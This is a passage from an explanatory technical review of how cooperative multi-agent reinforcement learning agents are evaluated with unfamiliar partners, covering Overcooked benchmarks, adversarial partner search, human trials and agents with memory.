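Overlap between training and test partners probably explains much of the result in the last row, because a third of the full training pool consisted of untrained agents. The researchers acknowledge that success with such partners may not be surprising. The result with the clone is better evidence, because the clone learned from human recordings and had no counterpart in the pool. The early checkpoints more than doubled the score with the clone, so their benefit was not limited to partners like those in training. They also helped in games with 114 human participants.

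The method can prepare an agent only for behaviour in its training pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient than tomato soup, and all the self-play partners made onion soup. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. A held-out pool made by the same method would also contain only partners that make onion soup, so the agent could score well on it and the evaluator would miss the problem.

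In more recent tests, Fictitious Co-Play scored well below the best methods on some tasks. Kang and colleagues used a game where four agents start in the centre of a small grid and each has to reach a different goal, so there are 24 ways to divide the goals. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but only 236 in cross-play, where ordinary self-play agents scored 77. Using the state-avoiding partners described earlier raised the cross-play score to 957.

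Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but used the official implementations of the others, which may have widened the gap.

### Melting Pot

Researchers still use Melting Pot, another design from 2021. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 test scenarios with bots trained by reinforcement learning, so people did not have to write each bot by hand. Many of the games give players conflicting interests, so a partner may be selfish as well as unfamiliar.

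In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), each scenario combines a substrate (the physical environment and its rules) with a background population of bots. The agents under test, called the focal population, have trained on the substrate but not with these bots. A low score is therefore more likely to come from the unfamiliar partners than from an unfamiliar map, although the bots can still lead the agents into unfamiliar states.

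Most scenarios mix the bots with members of the focal population, which can hide a failure to cooperate with strangers. If seven familiar agents share a game with one stranger, the seven may do well by working with one another and ignoring the stranger. This ability is useful in a large group, but it would not help in a two-player kitchen, where the stranger is the only partner.

A small set of fixed bots also covers few of the ways a partner might behave. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) evaluates an agent in one Melting Pot game with the three official bots: one that cooperates, one that defects and one that mixes the two. Playing 100 games with each bot makes the average more precise but does not test the agent with any other kind of partner.

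### ZSC-Eval

ZSC-Eval, which dates from 2023, generates partners by giving them preferences. If r is the normal reward, the partner instead receives

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ records whether an event has occurred, such as picking up a dish, and each w is the partner's liking or dislike for that event. A large positive weight on dishes produces a partner who keeps fetching them. The normal reward remains in the formula so that the partner still has a reason to serve soup. Limits on the size and number of the weights rule out the strangest preferences.

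The partner trains with this reward alongside a second agent, which trains with the normal reward. The second agent approximates the best response to the partner, which is the policy that gets the most reward when paired with it.

Wang and colleagues then choose partners whose best responses differ, because partners can behave differently without requiring anything different from the agent. For example, one partner might idle in the left corner of a kitchen and another in the right, but the agent should do all the cooking with either. To measure variety, they count the events in each best response's games and calculate the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the best responses. For two best responses, each described by a list of numbers scaled to length one, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity, so it is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses with nothing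 in common.

Finally, they divide the agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. Suppose an agent earns 150 points with a fast partner whose best response would earn 200, and 10 points with a slow partner whose best response would earn 40. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.25. An average of raw points would barely reflect the slow partner, even though the agent does much worse with that partner.

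Wang and colleagues combine the ratios with an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of extreme values, but it can remove the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. If an agent has a ratio of 0.8 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five, the ordinary mean is 0.6 and the interquartile mean is 0.8. Evaluators testing robustness should therefore also report the lowest ratio.

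To check their artificial partners, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with people, then compared that ranking with the rankings from play with the artificial partners. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Evaluation partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
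| Behaviour clones | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ranking of methods with ZSC-Eval partners matched the ranking with people at least as well as the rankings with other partners did, but the comparison covers only five methods. At that size, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent methods have swapped places, and a random order would have a 5 in 120 chance of correlating at least that well.

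The last row contains stronger evidence against testing with self-play agents. Ordinary self-play training came last with every kind of partner, and this easy agreement raises the correlations. Without that method, the correlation for self-play partners in Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.8, because the methods that came first and fourth with people traded places when tested with self-play partners.

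ZSC-Eval's test partners may also resemble the partners used in training, because one of the five methods trains its agents with partners that have hidden preferences, as ZSC-Eval's do. In Coordination Ring, this method ranked second with ZSC-Eval partners and third with people. Such an overlap would favor the method with ZSC-Eval partners, but a difference of one place is too small to establish that it did.

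Wang and colleagues also found that agents performed worse relative to the best response when paired with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training populations also helped less with expert partners. They suspect that existing methods produce too few kinds of skilled partner. Testing mainly with beginners would not reveal this weakness.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* still uses preference-based partners, selecting 12 for each kitchen from 60 candidates. The agent plays both starting roles with each partner, because a policy may work in only one role.

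### New kitchens and new partners together

The tests above keep the kitchen the same. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, a benchmark published in 2025, changes the kitchen and the partner together. Ruhdorfer and his colleagues trained agents in generated kitchens and tested them in the five original ones, which the agents had never seen.

They compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens:

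- **Domain randomisation** places the walls and objects at random.
- **PLR** replays the random kitchens that it rates as most useful for learning.
- **ACCEL** makes small edits to earlier kitchens.
- **PAIRED** trains a second program to design kitchens that one agent handles much better than another.

They combined each method with three network architectures, all of which can carry information between steps. The first was a convolutional network followed by an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The second, SoftMoE-LSTM, replaced part of the first with a layer of specialised sub-networks. The third used S5 layers instead of an LSTM. They ran each combination with five seeds and trained each agent for about 400 million steps.

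The table shows the average reward per game when agents played with copies of themselves in the five test kitchens. The oracle is an agent that trained in those kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Convolutional + LSTM | SoftMoE-LSTM | Convolutional + S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2.84 | 4.21 | 0.06 |
| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 | 0.02 |
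| Oracle | 204.44 | 216.76 | 166.63 |

Even the best combination averaged less than one soup per game, about 6 percent of the oracle's score, and served two or more soups in only 14.6 percent of games. The oracle scores show that the networks could learn all five kitchens, so the failure came from what the agents had trained on. PAIRED's advantage also depended on the architecture. With the ordinary LSTM network, random kitchens produced better agents than PAIRED did.

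The researchers then tested the SoftMoE-LSTM agents in 32 more kitchens, including mirrored, rotated and narrowed versions of simple layouts. PAIRED again had the highest average, at 19.9 points, followed by domain randomisation at 13.1. But in one group of narrowed kitchens, domain randomisation scored 11.3 and PAIRED 4.7. The scores varied widely, whereas an agent that had learned a general way to cook would do about equally well in a kitchen and its mirror image.

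Part of the difficulty is generating useful kitchens to practice in. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to cook in, for example because a wall cut off something the cooks needed. The training methods also tended to settle on simple, open kitchens where agents could earn reward early. The agents then did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects.

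For the partner test, the team trained two populations of 24 agents for each original kitchen, one with Fictitious Co-Play and one with MEP. Each population included weak, average and skilled players. With these partners, the best PAIRED agent scored higher than an agent that stood still, but often only slightly higher than one that moved at random. It scored well below the oracle. It also did badly in the three more complex kitchens when it played with PAIRED agents from other training runs.

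The team concluded that current methods do not generalise to new kitchens or new partners. The evidence about kitchens is stronger. If an agent can barely serve soup with a copy of itself, its score cannot fall much when its partner changes, so a low score with new partners does not show how well it could adapt to them. The oracle's results with the same partners isolate the effect of the partner better, because the kitchens are not new to the oracle.

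A 2025 method trained agents in many variations of the original kitchens, but these agents averaged only 0.46 points in the 32 additional kitchens. Zhang and colleagues have since developed a method that varies partners and kitchens together during training.

### Why an unrestricted adversary shows nothing

A fixed set of partners may happen to miss an agent's weakness. An adversary is a program that searches for the weakness directly, by looking for the partner policy ρ that gives the agent's policy π the lowest score:

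min over ρ of S(π, ρ)

In a kitchen where a partner ρ₀ can prevent every delivery by blocking the serving area, S(π, ρ₀) = 0 for every agent policy π. Testing with this partner therefore can't distinguish a good agent from a useless one. Training with it doesn't help either, because no change in the agent's policy would earn any reward. Knott and colleagues also doubted that an agent trained against a more limited adversary would be ready to work with real people.

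One remedy is to search for high regret, which is the difference between what some other agent could earn with the partner and what the agent under test earns:

regret = max over π′ of S(π′, ρ) − S(π, ρ)

A partner who always blocks the serving area produces a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, so a search for high regret does not favor it. But a partner who cooperates only with agents that give a secret signal, and blocks everyone else, would produce high regret even though no newcomer could be expected to know the signal. *ROTATE* (2025) also requires the partner to be competent, because an unrestricted search for regret may produce partners who do badly with anyone.

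### Rational Policy Gradient

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) restrict the adversary in another way, by requiring it to be rational. They define this as playing a best response to at least one possible policy of the other player. In the following example game, both players receive the number shown.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
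|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the agent always plays A, an unrestricted adversary plays E, and the agent can do nothing about it. But E is never a best response, since C or D always earns more. A rational adversary instead plays D, the best response to B. The agent can learn from this loss by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p, its worst result with a rational partner is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.5.

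In a game as large as Overcooked, a program can't check every policy to see whether the adversary's is a best response to one of them. Lauffer and colleagues instead add another agent, the manipulator. To find a weakness in an agent that has finished training, they use three players:

- The **victim** is the agent under test, and its policy stays fixed.
- The **base agent** is the partner that the search will produce. It trains with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it tries to earn as much reward as possible.
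- The **manipulator** tries to lower the victim's score in games between the victim and the base agent. It never plays in those games, so it can affect them only through what it teaches the base agent.

Let θ be the numbers that define the base agent's policy and μ those that define the manipulator's. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A temporary copy of the base agent takes one or more learning steps with the manipulator. For one step, θ′ = θ + α∇U(θ, μ), where U is their shared reward, ∇U is the direction in which changing θ raises it fastest, and α is the size of the step.
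2. The temporary copy plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator calculates how a small change in μ would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the victim's score. It adjusts μ to make the score lower.
4. The real base agent takes one learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

For example, if a manipulator always walks anticlockwise, the base agent learns to do the same to avoid collisions. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator. If the victim walks clockwise, the base agent collides with it. The base agent has only learned to cooperate, but with a partner whose habits differ from the victim's.

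The formal definition of rationality excludes no policy in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each cook needs the other. If one cook never does anything, the other earns zero with every policy, so every policy is a best response, including blocking. The training procedure is stricter in practice, because a base agent that earns zero whatever it does has no incentive to learn to block. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the procedure always produces rational partners.

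### Partner-play regularisation

A base agent that trains only with its manipulator may never see the states that arise in games with the victim. The manipulator could then lower the score by keeping the base agent's experience narrow. The base agent would freeze or wander when playing with the victim, and the result would reflect its own lack of robustness to unfamiliar states instead of a weakness in the victim.

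Partner-play regularisation prevents this by adding some games with the victim to the base agent's training, with a small weight ε:

(1 − ε) × reward with the manipulator + ε × reward with the victim

Lauffer and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 in Overcooked. A larger value gives the base agent more incentive to cooperate with the victim, which makes real weaknesses harder to find. If the coefficient is too large, the manipulator loses all influence.

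### What the rational adversaries found

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 points with its usual partner but only 4.6 with the partner that the search found, or twelve soups per game compared with about one every four games. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the new partner moved anticlockwise. A person could easily move anticlockwise too, so this failure is much more informative than one caused by a blocked serving area.

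The researchers also tested agents in a game where two players collect red or green coins and earn a reward if their colours match. In this version, neither player can see where the other is. The table compares two searches for rational partners, one for the lowest score and the other for the highest regret.

| How the victim trained | End of training | Lowest-score search | Highest-regret search |
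|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational low-score partners | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational high-regret partners | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first search found almost nothing wrong with the self-play agent, but the second reduced its score to 0.16. An evaluator who ran only the first search could have wrongly concluded that the agent was robust. The agent that did best in the highest-regret search had trained against partners from the same kind of search, so another type of adversary might still find a weakness in it.

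Rational adversaries can also help researchers find out whether a kitchen allows incompatible strategies. In Cramped Room, agents trained to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. The cross-play score was low because the agents blocked the dish dispenser to stop their partners from working, not because their strategies were very different. With the rationality restriction, agents trained the same way scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play.

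When Lauffer and colleagues trained agents this way in more complex kitchens, the agents cooperated much better with partners from other training runs than self-play agents did. In Forced Coordination, agents in only one of the two roles adapted to almost any partner's way of passing onions.

Training a set of agents with manipulators took about three times as long as training them without, and the method's calculations are stable only with large batches of games. Because the policies respond only to the current observation, the experiments provide no evidence about partners whom an agent can recognise only from their earlier behaviour.

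### Trials with people

People behave in ways that no designer thought to include in a population of simulated partners, and they can report problems that the score doesn't measure. In the 2021 trial of Fictitious Co-Play, agents trained with two of the other methods did not differ significantly in the number of soups they served with people, but participants clearly preferred the agents trained with a behaviour clone.

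The team score can also stay the same while people change how they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which teams of one person and one agent performed about equally well from game to game, while the people took on a larger share of the deliveries. The team score alone would not have shown that the people were adjusting to the agent.

But human trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Knott and colleagues found them too noisy to measure robustness without huge samples, and recent trials are still small. For example, in 2026 Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, assigned each to one of two kitchens, and had them play one game with each of six agents, each from a different method. Participants also rated whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them.

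This gives 73 games per method. A failure that occurs in one game out of 200 would not appear in a sample of that size about 69 percent of the time. Even if all 73 games went perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The researchers drew each agent at random from eight training runs, so each trained agent played with only nine people on average, and a flaw in one of the eight could easily go unnoticed.

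More games per person would help less than the total suggests. If scores vary between people with standard deviation a, and between games by the same person with standard deviation b, the standard error for n people who each play k games is

SE = √( (a² + b²/k) / n )

Suppose a is 30 points and b is 40. If 73 people play one game with each agent, the standard error is 5.9 points. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play eight games with each agent. With the same a and b, its standard error would be 5.5 points, only slightly lower despite nearly four times as many games. In both trials, each person played with every agent, which makes comparisons between agents more precise because each player's skill affects every agent's average.

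Longer games have a similar benefit. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to reduce randomness and partly to give agents time to adapt. But longer games don't increase the variety of people in a trial.

The order of play can also distort results. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 participants played with the agents in random order but always played the three kitchens in the same order. Comparisons between agents are therefore fairer than comparisons between kitchens, because participants had more practice by the last kitchen. The study also included teams of two people and one agent, which most trials leave out.

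### Average scores and hand-written tests

An agent's average score over partners can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, because full games reach situations that a test writer would not have listed. The average also gives common problems more weight than rare ones, which is useful if the partners resemble future users. But it can hide a complete failure with one partner. Reporting each partner's score separately would reveal that failure, though someone would still have to watch the games to find the cause.

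A hand-written test starts from a known situation, so a failure is easier to explain. It can also cover behaviour that is missing from a partner population. For example, if every partner in the population keeps working, playing more games will not show what the agent does when its partner leaves the keyboard. A test with a motionless partner shows this in a few seconds, but it does not measure how often users will leave.

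An adversary can find situations for a test writer to add. For example, the anticlockwise partner in Cramped Room could become a test in which the two cooks meet face to face on their way around the kitchen. The agent would pass if both cooks got past each other within a few steps. The test would need versions with the partner moving in each direction, since an agent that always walks clockwise would pass in only one of them. If the partner's position and the way it faces show where it is heading, this is a test of agent robustness, and an agent without memory can pass it.

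## Comparing agents with and without memory

To measure the effect of memory, an evaluator has to compare agents that differ in little besides memory, on a task where remembering the partner helps. Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) built such a task in Overcooked. The agent's partners work at different speeds, which it cannot tell from a single view of the kitchen.

### Partners who work at different speeds

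Mon-Williams and colleagues split the cooking into two subtasks, filling the pot and serving the soup, and trained a separate feedforward network for each. All partners use the same two networks and differ only in their cooldowns, the number of time steps they wait between actions on each subtask. The agent under test has a cooldown of 2 for everything and an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on.

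In an invented example, filling the pot takes 12 actions, serving takes 8, and the cooks work in parallel. A cook with a cooldown of c acts once every c + 1 steps. The table gives the steps per soup, which depend on the cook who takes longer.

| Partner's cooldowns | Partner fills the pot | Partner serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the pot, 9 for serving | 24 | 80 |
| 9 for the pot, 1 for serving | 120 | 36 |

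If the two partners are equally common, an agent that knew their speeds would average 13.9 soups in a 400-step game, while an agent that always told its partner to fill the pot would average 10. That knowledge raises the average by 39 percent, compared with 3 percent in the earlier example of the absent partner and the finished soup. Training for average reward therefore rewards a recurrent network much more for learning about its partner in this game.

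The study compared a recurrent agent trained using PPO with varied partners to a feedforward agent and to a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. Across five small kitchens, the recurrent agent trained with varied partners earned more reward than either. It was also better at giving each partner the subtask that partner did faster. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the higher reward, which could also result from the agent being better at cooking.

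The result depended on the agent's own speed. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself, but it struggled to learn an effective policy when they made it slower.

For each kitchen, the researchers trained each type of agent five times and kept the run with the highest reward. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice favours methods whose results vary more. If the standard deviation were 2 soups for recurrent runs and 1 soup for feedforward runs, the recurrent agents would appear better by about 1.2 soups on average, even if both methods had the same mean. Scores for all five runs would show how much of the difference came from this selection.

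### How new the test partners were

The training partners had cooldowns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 for each subtask, and the test partners had cooldowns of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Both lists contain 2 and 3, so 4 of the 25 possible test pairs are also training pairs. Every other test value differs by 1 from a training value. The biggest change is at a cooldown of 0, where a partner acts twice as often as one with a cooldown of 1.

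Mon-Williams and colleagues describe 24 test partners as unseen, but these lists allow only 21 new pairs. They also analysed the agents' hidden states with 46 partners, more than the test list allows, so some of those partners must have had other cooldowns.

The test partners also choose their moves with the same networks as the training partners, so the agents had to estimate the same two numbers as in training, at similar values. The results are little evidence of how the agents would respond to a partner who walks around the kitchen in the opposite direction or leaves the keyboard.

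### Reading a partner's speed from the hidden state

Mon-Williams and colleagues predicted a partner's speed from the hidden state using linear probes, which are classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of the numbers in it. They trained the probes on hidden states averaged from the start of a game up to a chosen step. They ran 20 games with each partner, using 16 for training and 4 for testing.

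They probed the two recurrent agents described above, one trained with varied partners and the other with a single partner, and a third recurrent agent that trained with varied partners but could not assign their subtasks. Accuracy was highest for the agent that trained with varied partners and could assign their subtasks, lower for the agent trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent that could not assign subtasks.

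The researchers' explanation is that an agent has less use for a partner's speeds if it cannot influence what the partner does. In the table above, the agent benefits from knowing the speeds because it chooses the column. If it had no choice, the speeds could still help it time its own moves, but they would be much less useful. Training would then do less to make the network store them.

The agents may also have had different opportunities to learn the partner's speeds. An agent that assigns subtasks can try its partner on both subtasks early in the game. The other agent could not assign subtasks, and the researchers switched its partner's subtask halfway through, so it may have seen only one speed until then. A fairer comparison would feed the same recorded observations to both networks and probe the resulting hidden states.

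A successful probe does not prove that the agent uses the information. The agent trained with one partner never needed to tell partners apart, yet the probes could predict something about their speeds from its hidden state. If a network keeps track of how full the pot is, its hidden state will also contain some information about how fast the partner fills it. The researchers compared their probes with one trained on random numbers, but this does not rule out such incidental information. An untrained recurrent network would be a stricter baseline, because its hidden state also reflects what it has observed.

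An evaluator could test whether the agent uses the information by replacing its hidden state with one from a game with a different partner and checking whether the agent assigns a different subtask. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which an agent starts a game with the hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner. If it adapts sooner than an agent that starts with a reset hidden state, the stored information is useful.

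### A partner who changes halfway through a game

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another recurrent agent in games of 600 steps. In half of the games, the partner's speeds changed once, at a random step between 180 and 420. In the tests, the change always came at step 300 and reversed the partner's strengths, so a partner who had been fast at filling the pot and slow at serving became slow at filling and fast at serving.

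In all three kitchens tested, output fell after the change and then recovered. The agent also responded correctly, moving the partner from mostly filling the pot to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states came to resemble those from games where it had the second kind of partner throughout.

The agent had practised this kind of change in training, so the test does not show how it would handle an unexpected one. An agent trained only with constant partners might identify its partner early in a game and then ignore evidence of a change.

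Even an agent that adapts perfectly may not return to its old output. In the earlier example, the best possible rate is one soup every 24 steps before the reversal and one every 36 steps after it. The agent's output after the reversal should be compared with what it achieves when it has the second partner from the start. The speed of recovery is also hard to read from the graphs, because the researchers estimated output over a moving window of 50 steps. The step at which the agent first reassigns its partner would measure it more precisely.

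An agent could also recover by following a simple rule, such as trying the other subtask whenever soups arrive more slowly. This requires some memory of recent output, but no estimate of the partner's speeds. An evaluator could check for this by making the stove slower while leaving the partner unchanged. If the agent still reassigned its partner, it would probably be responding to the drop in output.

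### Detecting a change sooner

Earlier research on ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation without prior arrangement, often gave the agent a list of possible teammate types. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), such methods typically assume that a teammate's type never changes. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) dropped that assumption in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*.

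An agent with memory can be very slow to respond to a change if it assumes that its teammate's type is fixed. Suppose each of the teammate's actions favours its true type over another by 6 to 1. After 20 actions, the odds are 6²⁰ to 1. If the teammate then switches to the other type, the agent needs another 20 actions before it considers the two equally likely. If the agent instead allows for a 1 percent chance of a switch at each step, it is never more than 99 percent confident of the teammate's type before it sees the next action, and the new type becomes the more likely one after only three actions.

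Ravula and colleagues used a game where two predators, the agent and its teammate, have to catch the same prey, but the teammate may switch targets. The agent calculates how well each possible target explains each of the teammate's recent actions. A convolutional neural network then checks these results for signs that the target has changed. If it detects a change, the agent discards the evidence from before it. The table shows how accuracy depended on the number of recent actions given to the network.

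| Recent actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 22% |

When the detector used a history of only 10 or 14 actions, the team took longer to finish than with an agent that ignored the possibility of change. These short histories also slowed the team when the teammate never changed, probably because false alarms made the agent discard good evidence. With 20 actions, the detector did about as well as the simpler agent when the teammate stayed the same. A test of adaptation should therefore include games in which the teammate never changes.

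*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies the same problem in robots that share a manipulation task with a partner. Collisions after a change in the partner's behaviour fell from 2.34 per episode without a detector to between about 0.99 and 1.29 with one. In one comparison, every method detected more than 95 percent of the changes, so detection rates did not distinguish them. A method that revised its belief gradually kept a safer distance than one that received the correct answer and switched strategy immediately. An evaluator should therefore score the response to a change separately from its detection.

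### Agents that cannot see their partner

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the agent only its own position, the direction it was facing and the object it was holding, so it could not see the partner or the pot. The partner's only job was to prepare ingredients, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. Those used in the tests did so on 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100 percent of steps, so each was either very reliable or nearly useless.

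| Agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Feedforward | 1.08 |

The feedforward agent's low score is weak evidence about partner recognition. An agent that sees only its own square and has no memory cannot recall whether it has just visited the pot, so it would cook badly even with a partner it knew perfectly.

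The two recurrent agents are a better comparison, because both can remember what they have done. Training with varied partners raised the score by 63 percent. But the agent trained with one partner may also have had little practice with situations such as an empty pot, which could explain part of the difference.

The researchers conclude that the agents formed models of partners they could not see. A more direct test would count how often an agent fetches ingredients itself with reliable and unreliable partners. An agent that fetches more with unreliable partners is adapting to them, while one that fetches the same amount with both gets its higher score from a policy that works reasonably well with anyone.

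### When the agent can't give orders

Being able to assign subtasks makes it easier for the agent to learn about its partner, because it can choose a job and see how quickly the partner does it. In ordinary Overcooked, the agent learns how fast its partner serves only if the partner decides to serve, and the partner may refuse to change jobs. A human partner can also refuse, so the agent has more control over its partner in these experiments than it would have in real use.

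The agent that could not give its partners orders is closer to an agent in ordinary Overcooked, and its hidden state contained the least information about the partner's speeds. An agent with the same network might therefore learn much less about its partners in the ordinary game. An experiment could test this by replacing the orders with requests that partners follow only some of the time, then lowering that probability across several training runs.

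The experiments also used only one game, in kitchens no larger than five by five squares. Mon-Williams and colleagues chose kitchens that encourage cooks to work together. In a kitchen where each cook can work alone, an agent gains less from remembering its partner.

### Recurrent and transformer agents

*CooT* compares recurrent agents with a transformer, which processes a stretch of past steps together instead of summarising them in a hidden state. The transformer receives its last five games with the current partner. It was trained by supervised learning from agents that had each learned to work well with a particular partner. The study also trained feedforward and recurrent networks to copy these agents, and it included HSP, a recurrent agent trained by reinforcement learning with a varied population, as another comparison.

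The table shows the average reward per game with unseen partners.

| Kitchen | Feedforward clone | Recurrent clone | HSP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 109 | 106 | 134 | 129 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99 | 94 | 55 | 102 |
| Coordination Ring | 26 | 28 | 41 | 38 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 9 | 22 | 29 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 11 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| Average | 51 | 53 | 56 | 69 |

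The two clones provide the clearest evidence about memory because they learned the same way. The recurrent clone scored more than twice as much as the other in the kitchen with several recipes, but slightly less in the two kitchens where the cooks work in separate areas. On average, it scored only 2 points higher. A recurrent layer makes adaptation possible, but the agent also needs training that teaches it what to remember and a task where that information is useful.

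The transformer's higher average does not show that transformers adapt to partners better than recurrent networks, because the recurrent clone remembers only the current game and HSP learned by a different method. The amount of history also matters. In Coordination Ring, the transformer scored 34 with one past game, 41 with five and 36 with seven. The researchers suspect that older games become misleading as the transformer changes its own play. A fairer comparison would train both networks on the same data and let the recurrent network carry its hidden state across the same five games.

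In the trial with 36 people, the transformer averaged 63.5 points and the feedforward clone 51.0. HSP, which has a recurrent network, averaged 40.5. The agents differ in more than memory, but this is another case where an agent with a recurrent layer did worse than one without.

The test partners came from the same broad family as the training partners, since both groups included agents with preferences for events such as picking up dishes. To show that the groups differed, the researchers compared how likely each partner was to choose each action. The training partners differed more from the test partners than a random policy did. This is weak evidence that the test partners were new, because a random policy gives every action some probability and so never differs very much from any partner. The stronger evidence is that agents that had learned to work with one group scored low when paired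 with partners from the other.

The researchers also changed the transformer's partner between games. They used an active partner that disliked staying in one place, a still partner that liked it, and a partner that disliked picking up dishes. The table shows how many games the transformer needed to score as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch.

| Partners | From left to right | From right to left |
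|---|---|---|
| Active, still | 6 | 5 |
| Active, dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still, dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

The transformer's memory drops the oldest game whenever it adds a new one. By the sixth game after a switch, the memory contains no games with the old partner. The recoveries that took five or six games may therefore have happened mainly because the old games had left memory. The recoveries in one or two games are better evidence that the transformer responded to the new partner, unless the same way of playing already suited both partners.

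### Partners who learn

In the tests described so far, a partner's behaviour was either fixed or changed when the experimenter chose, but people also learn from what the agent does. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied recurrent agents with opponents that learn, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

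The researchers first trained an agent against many fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and find a good response. They then stopped its training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first agent's tendency to adapt and got it to cooperate on unfair terms. With one training method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. Under the game's payoffs, the first agent could then have averaged at most 0.5.

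An agent can therefore do well with many fixed partners and still have a weakness that a partner who is learning could find. Two cooks who share a reward have no reason to take points from each other, but a person may learn to stand still if the agent then takes over the work.

An evaluator could test this with a partner who pauses and then resumes work. The agent should take over during the pause and hand the work back when the partner resumes. An agent that never hands it back could pass the usual idle-partner test but do all the work for anyone who pauses once.

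Adaptation can also lead to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues trained learning agents partly with one another and partly with fixed opponents, the agents learned to cooperate. The agents defected if they received information about their opponent at the start of each game or if they trained without the fixed opponents. The researchers conclude that having to work out who the opponent was helped produce cooperation, although this result may not apply to games where both players already want the same outcome.

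### Language-model agents

A language-model agent's memory consists of the text in its context window (the text it can process at once) and any stored notes it can load back in. If an earlier message has dropped out of the window and left no trace in the notes or the remaining text, the agent cannot use it. Paired tests are therefore easier to build than for recurrent agents. An evaluator can write two histories that end in the same situation, or delete one note about the partner, and then check whether the agent acts differently.

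*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) tested agents based on ten language models in a game where two cooks work in separate parts of a kitchen and pass items across a counter. Only one cook knows the recipe, so they must talk to each other. The agents used existing models with instructions, a memory and a way to reflect on mistakes, but no reinforcement learning training for the game. Agents using GPT-4o completed 94 percent of attempts at the easiest of six levels and 4 percent at the hardest. The models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

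The method of scoring is still useful. For each task, the researchers wrote down the action sequences that lead to success. If a reference sequence has m actions, the agent has taken n, and D of the agent's actions match the reference in the right order, its efficiency score is

(1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

where β controls the penalty for unnecessary actions. With β = 1, an agent that has taken 8 actions and matched 6 out of 10 scores 12/18, or 0.67. A useful ninth action raises the score to 14/19, or 0.74, while a useless one lowers it to 12/19, or 0.63. The researchers use such changes to judge whether a request for help, or the response to it, moved the task forward.

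The main comparison varies the language model and task difficulty. To measure robustness to partners, an evaluator could keep one cook's model fixed and replace the second cook with one that ignores requests or stops replying halfway through. The score for each request would then help show whether the first cook noticed and changed its plan.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to produce a branching set of rules for playing Overcooked. The study compares this policy with reinforcement learning agents and other language-model agents. It also uses reduced versions of the policy to examine the roles of predicting the partner's behaviour and choosing an action based on that prediction. Other agents with memory also need both abilities, because an agent could correctly predict that its partner will keep standing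 still but leave the soup for the partner to deliver anyway.
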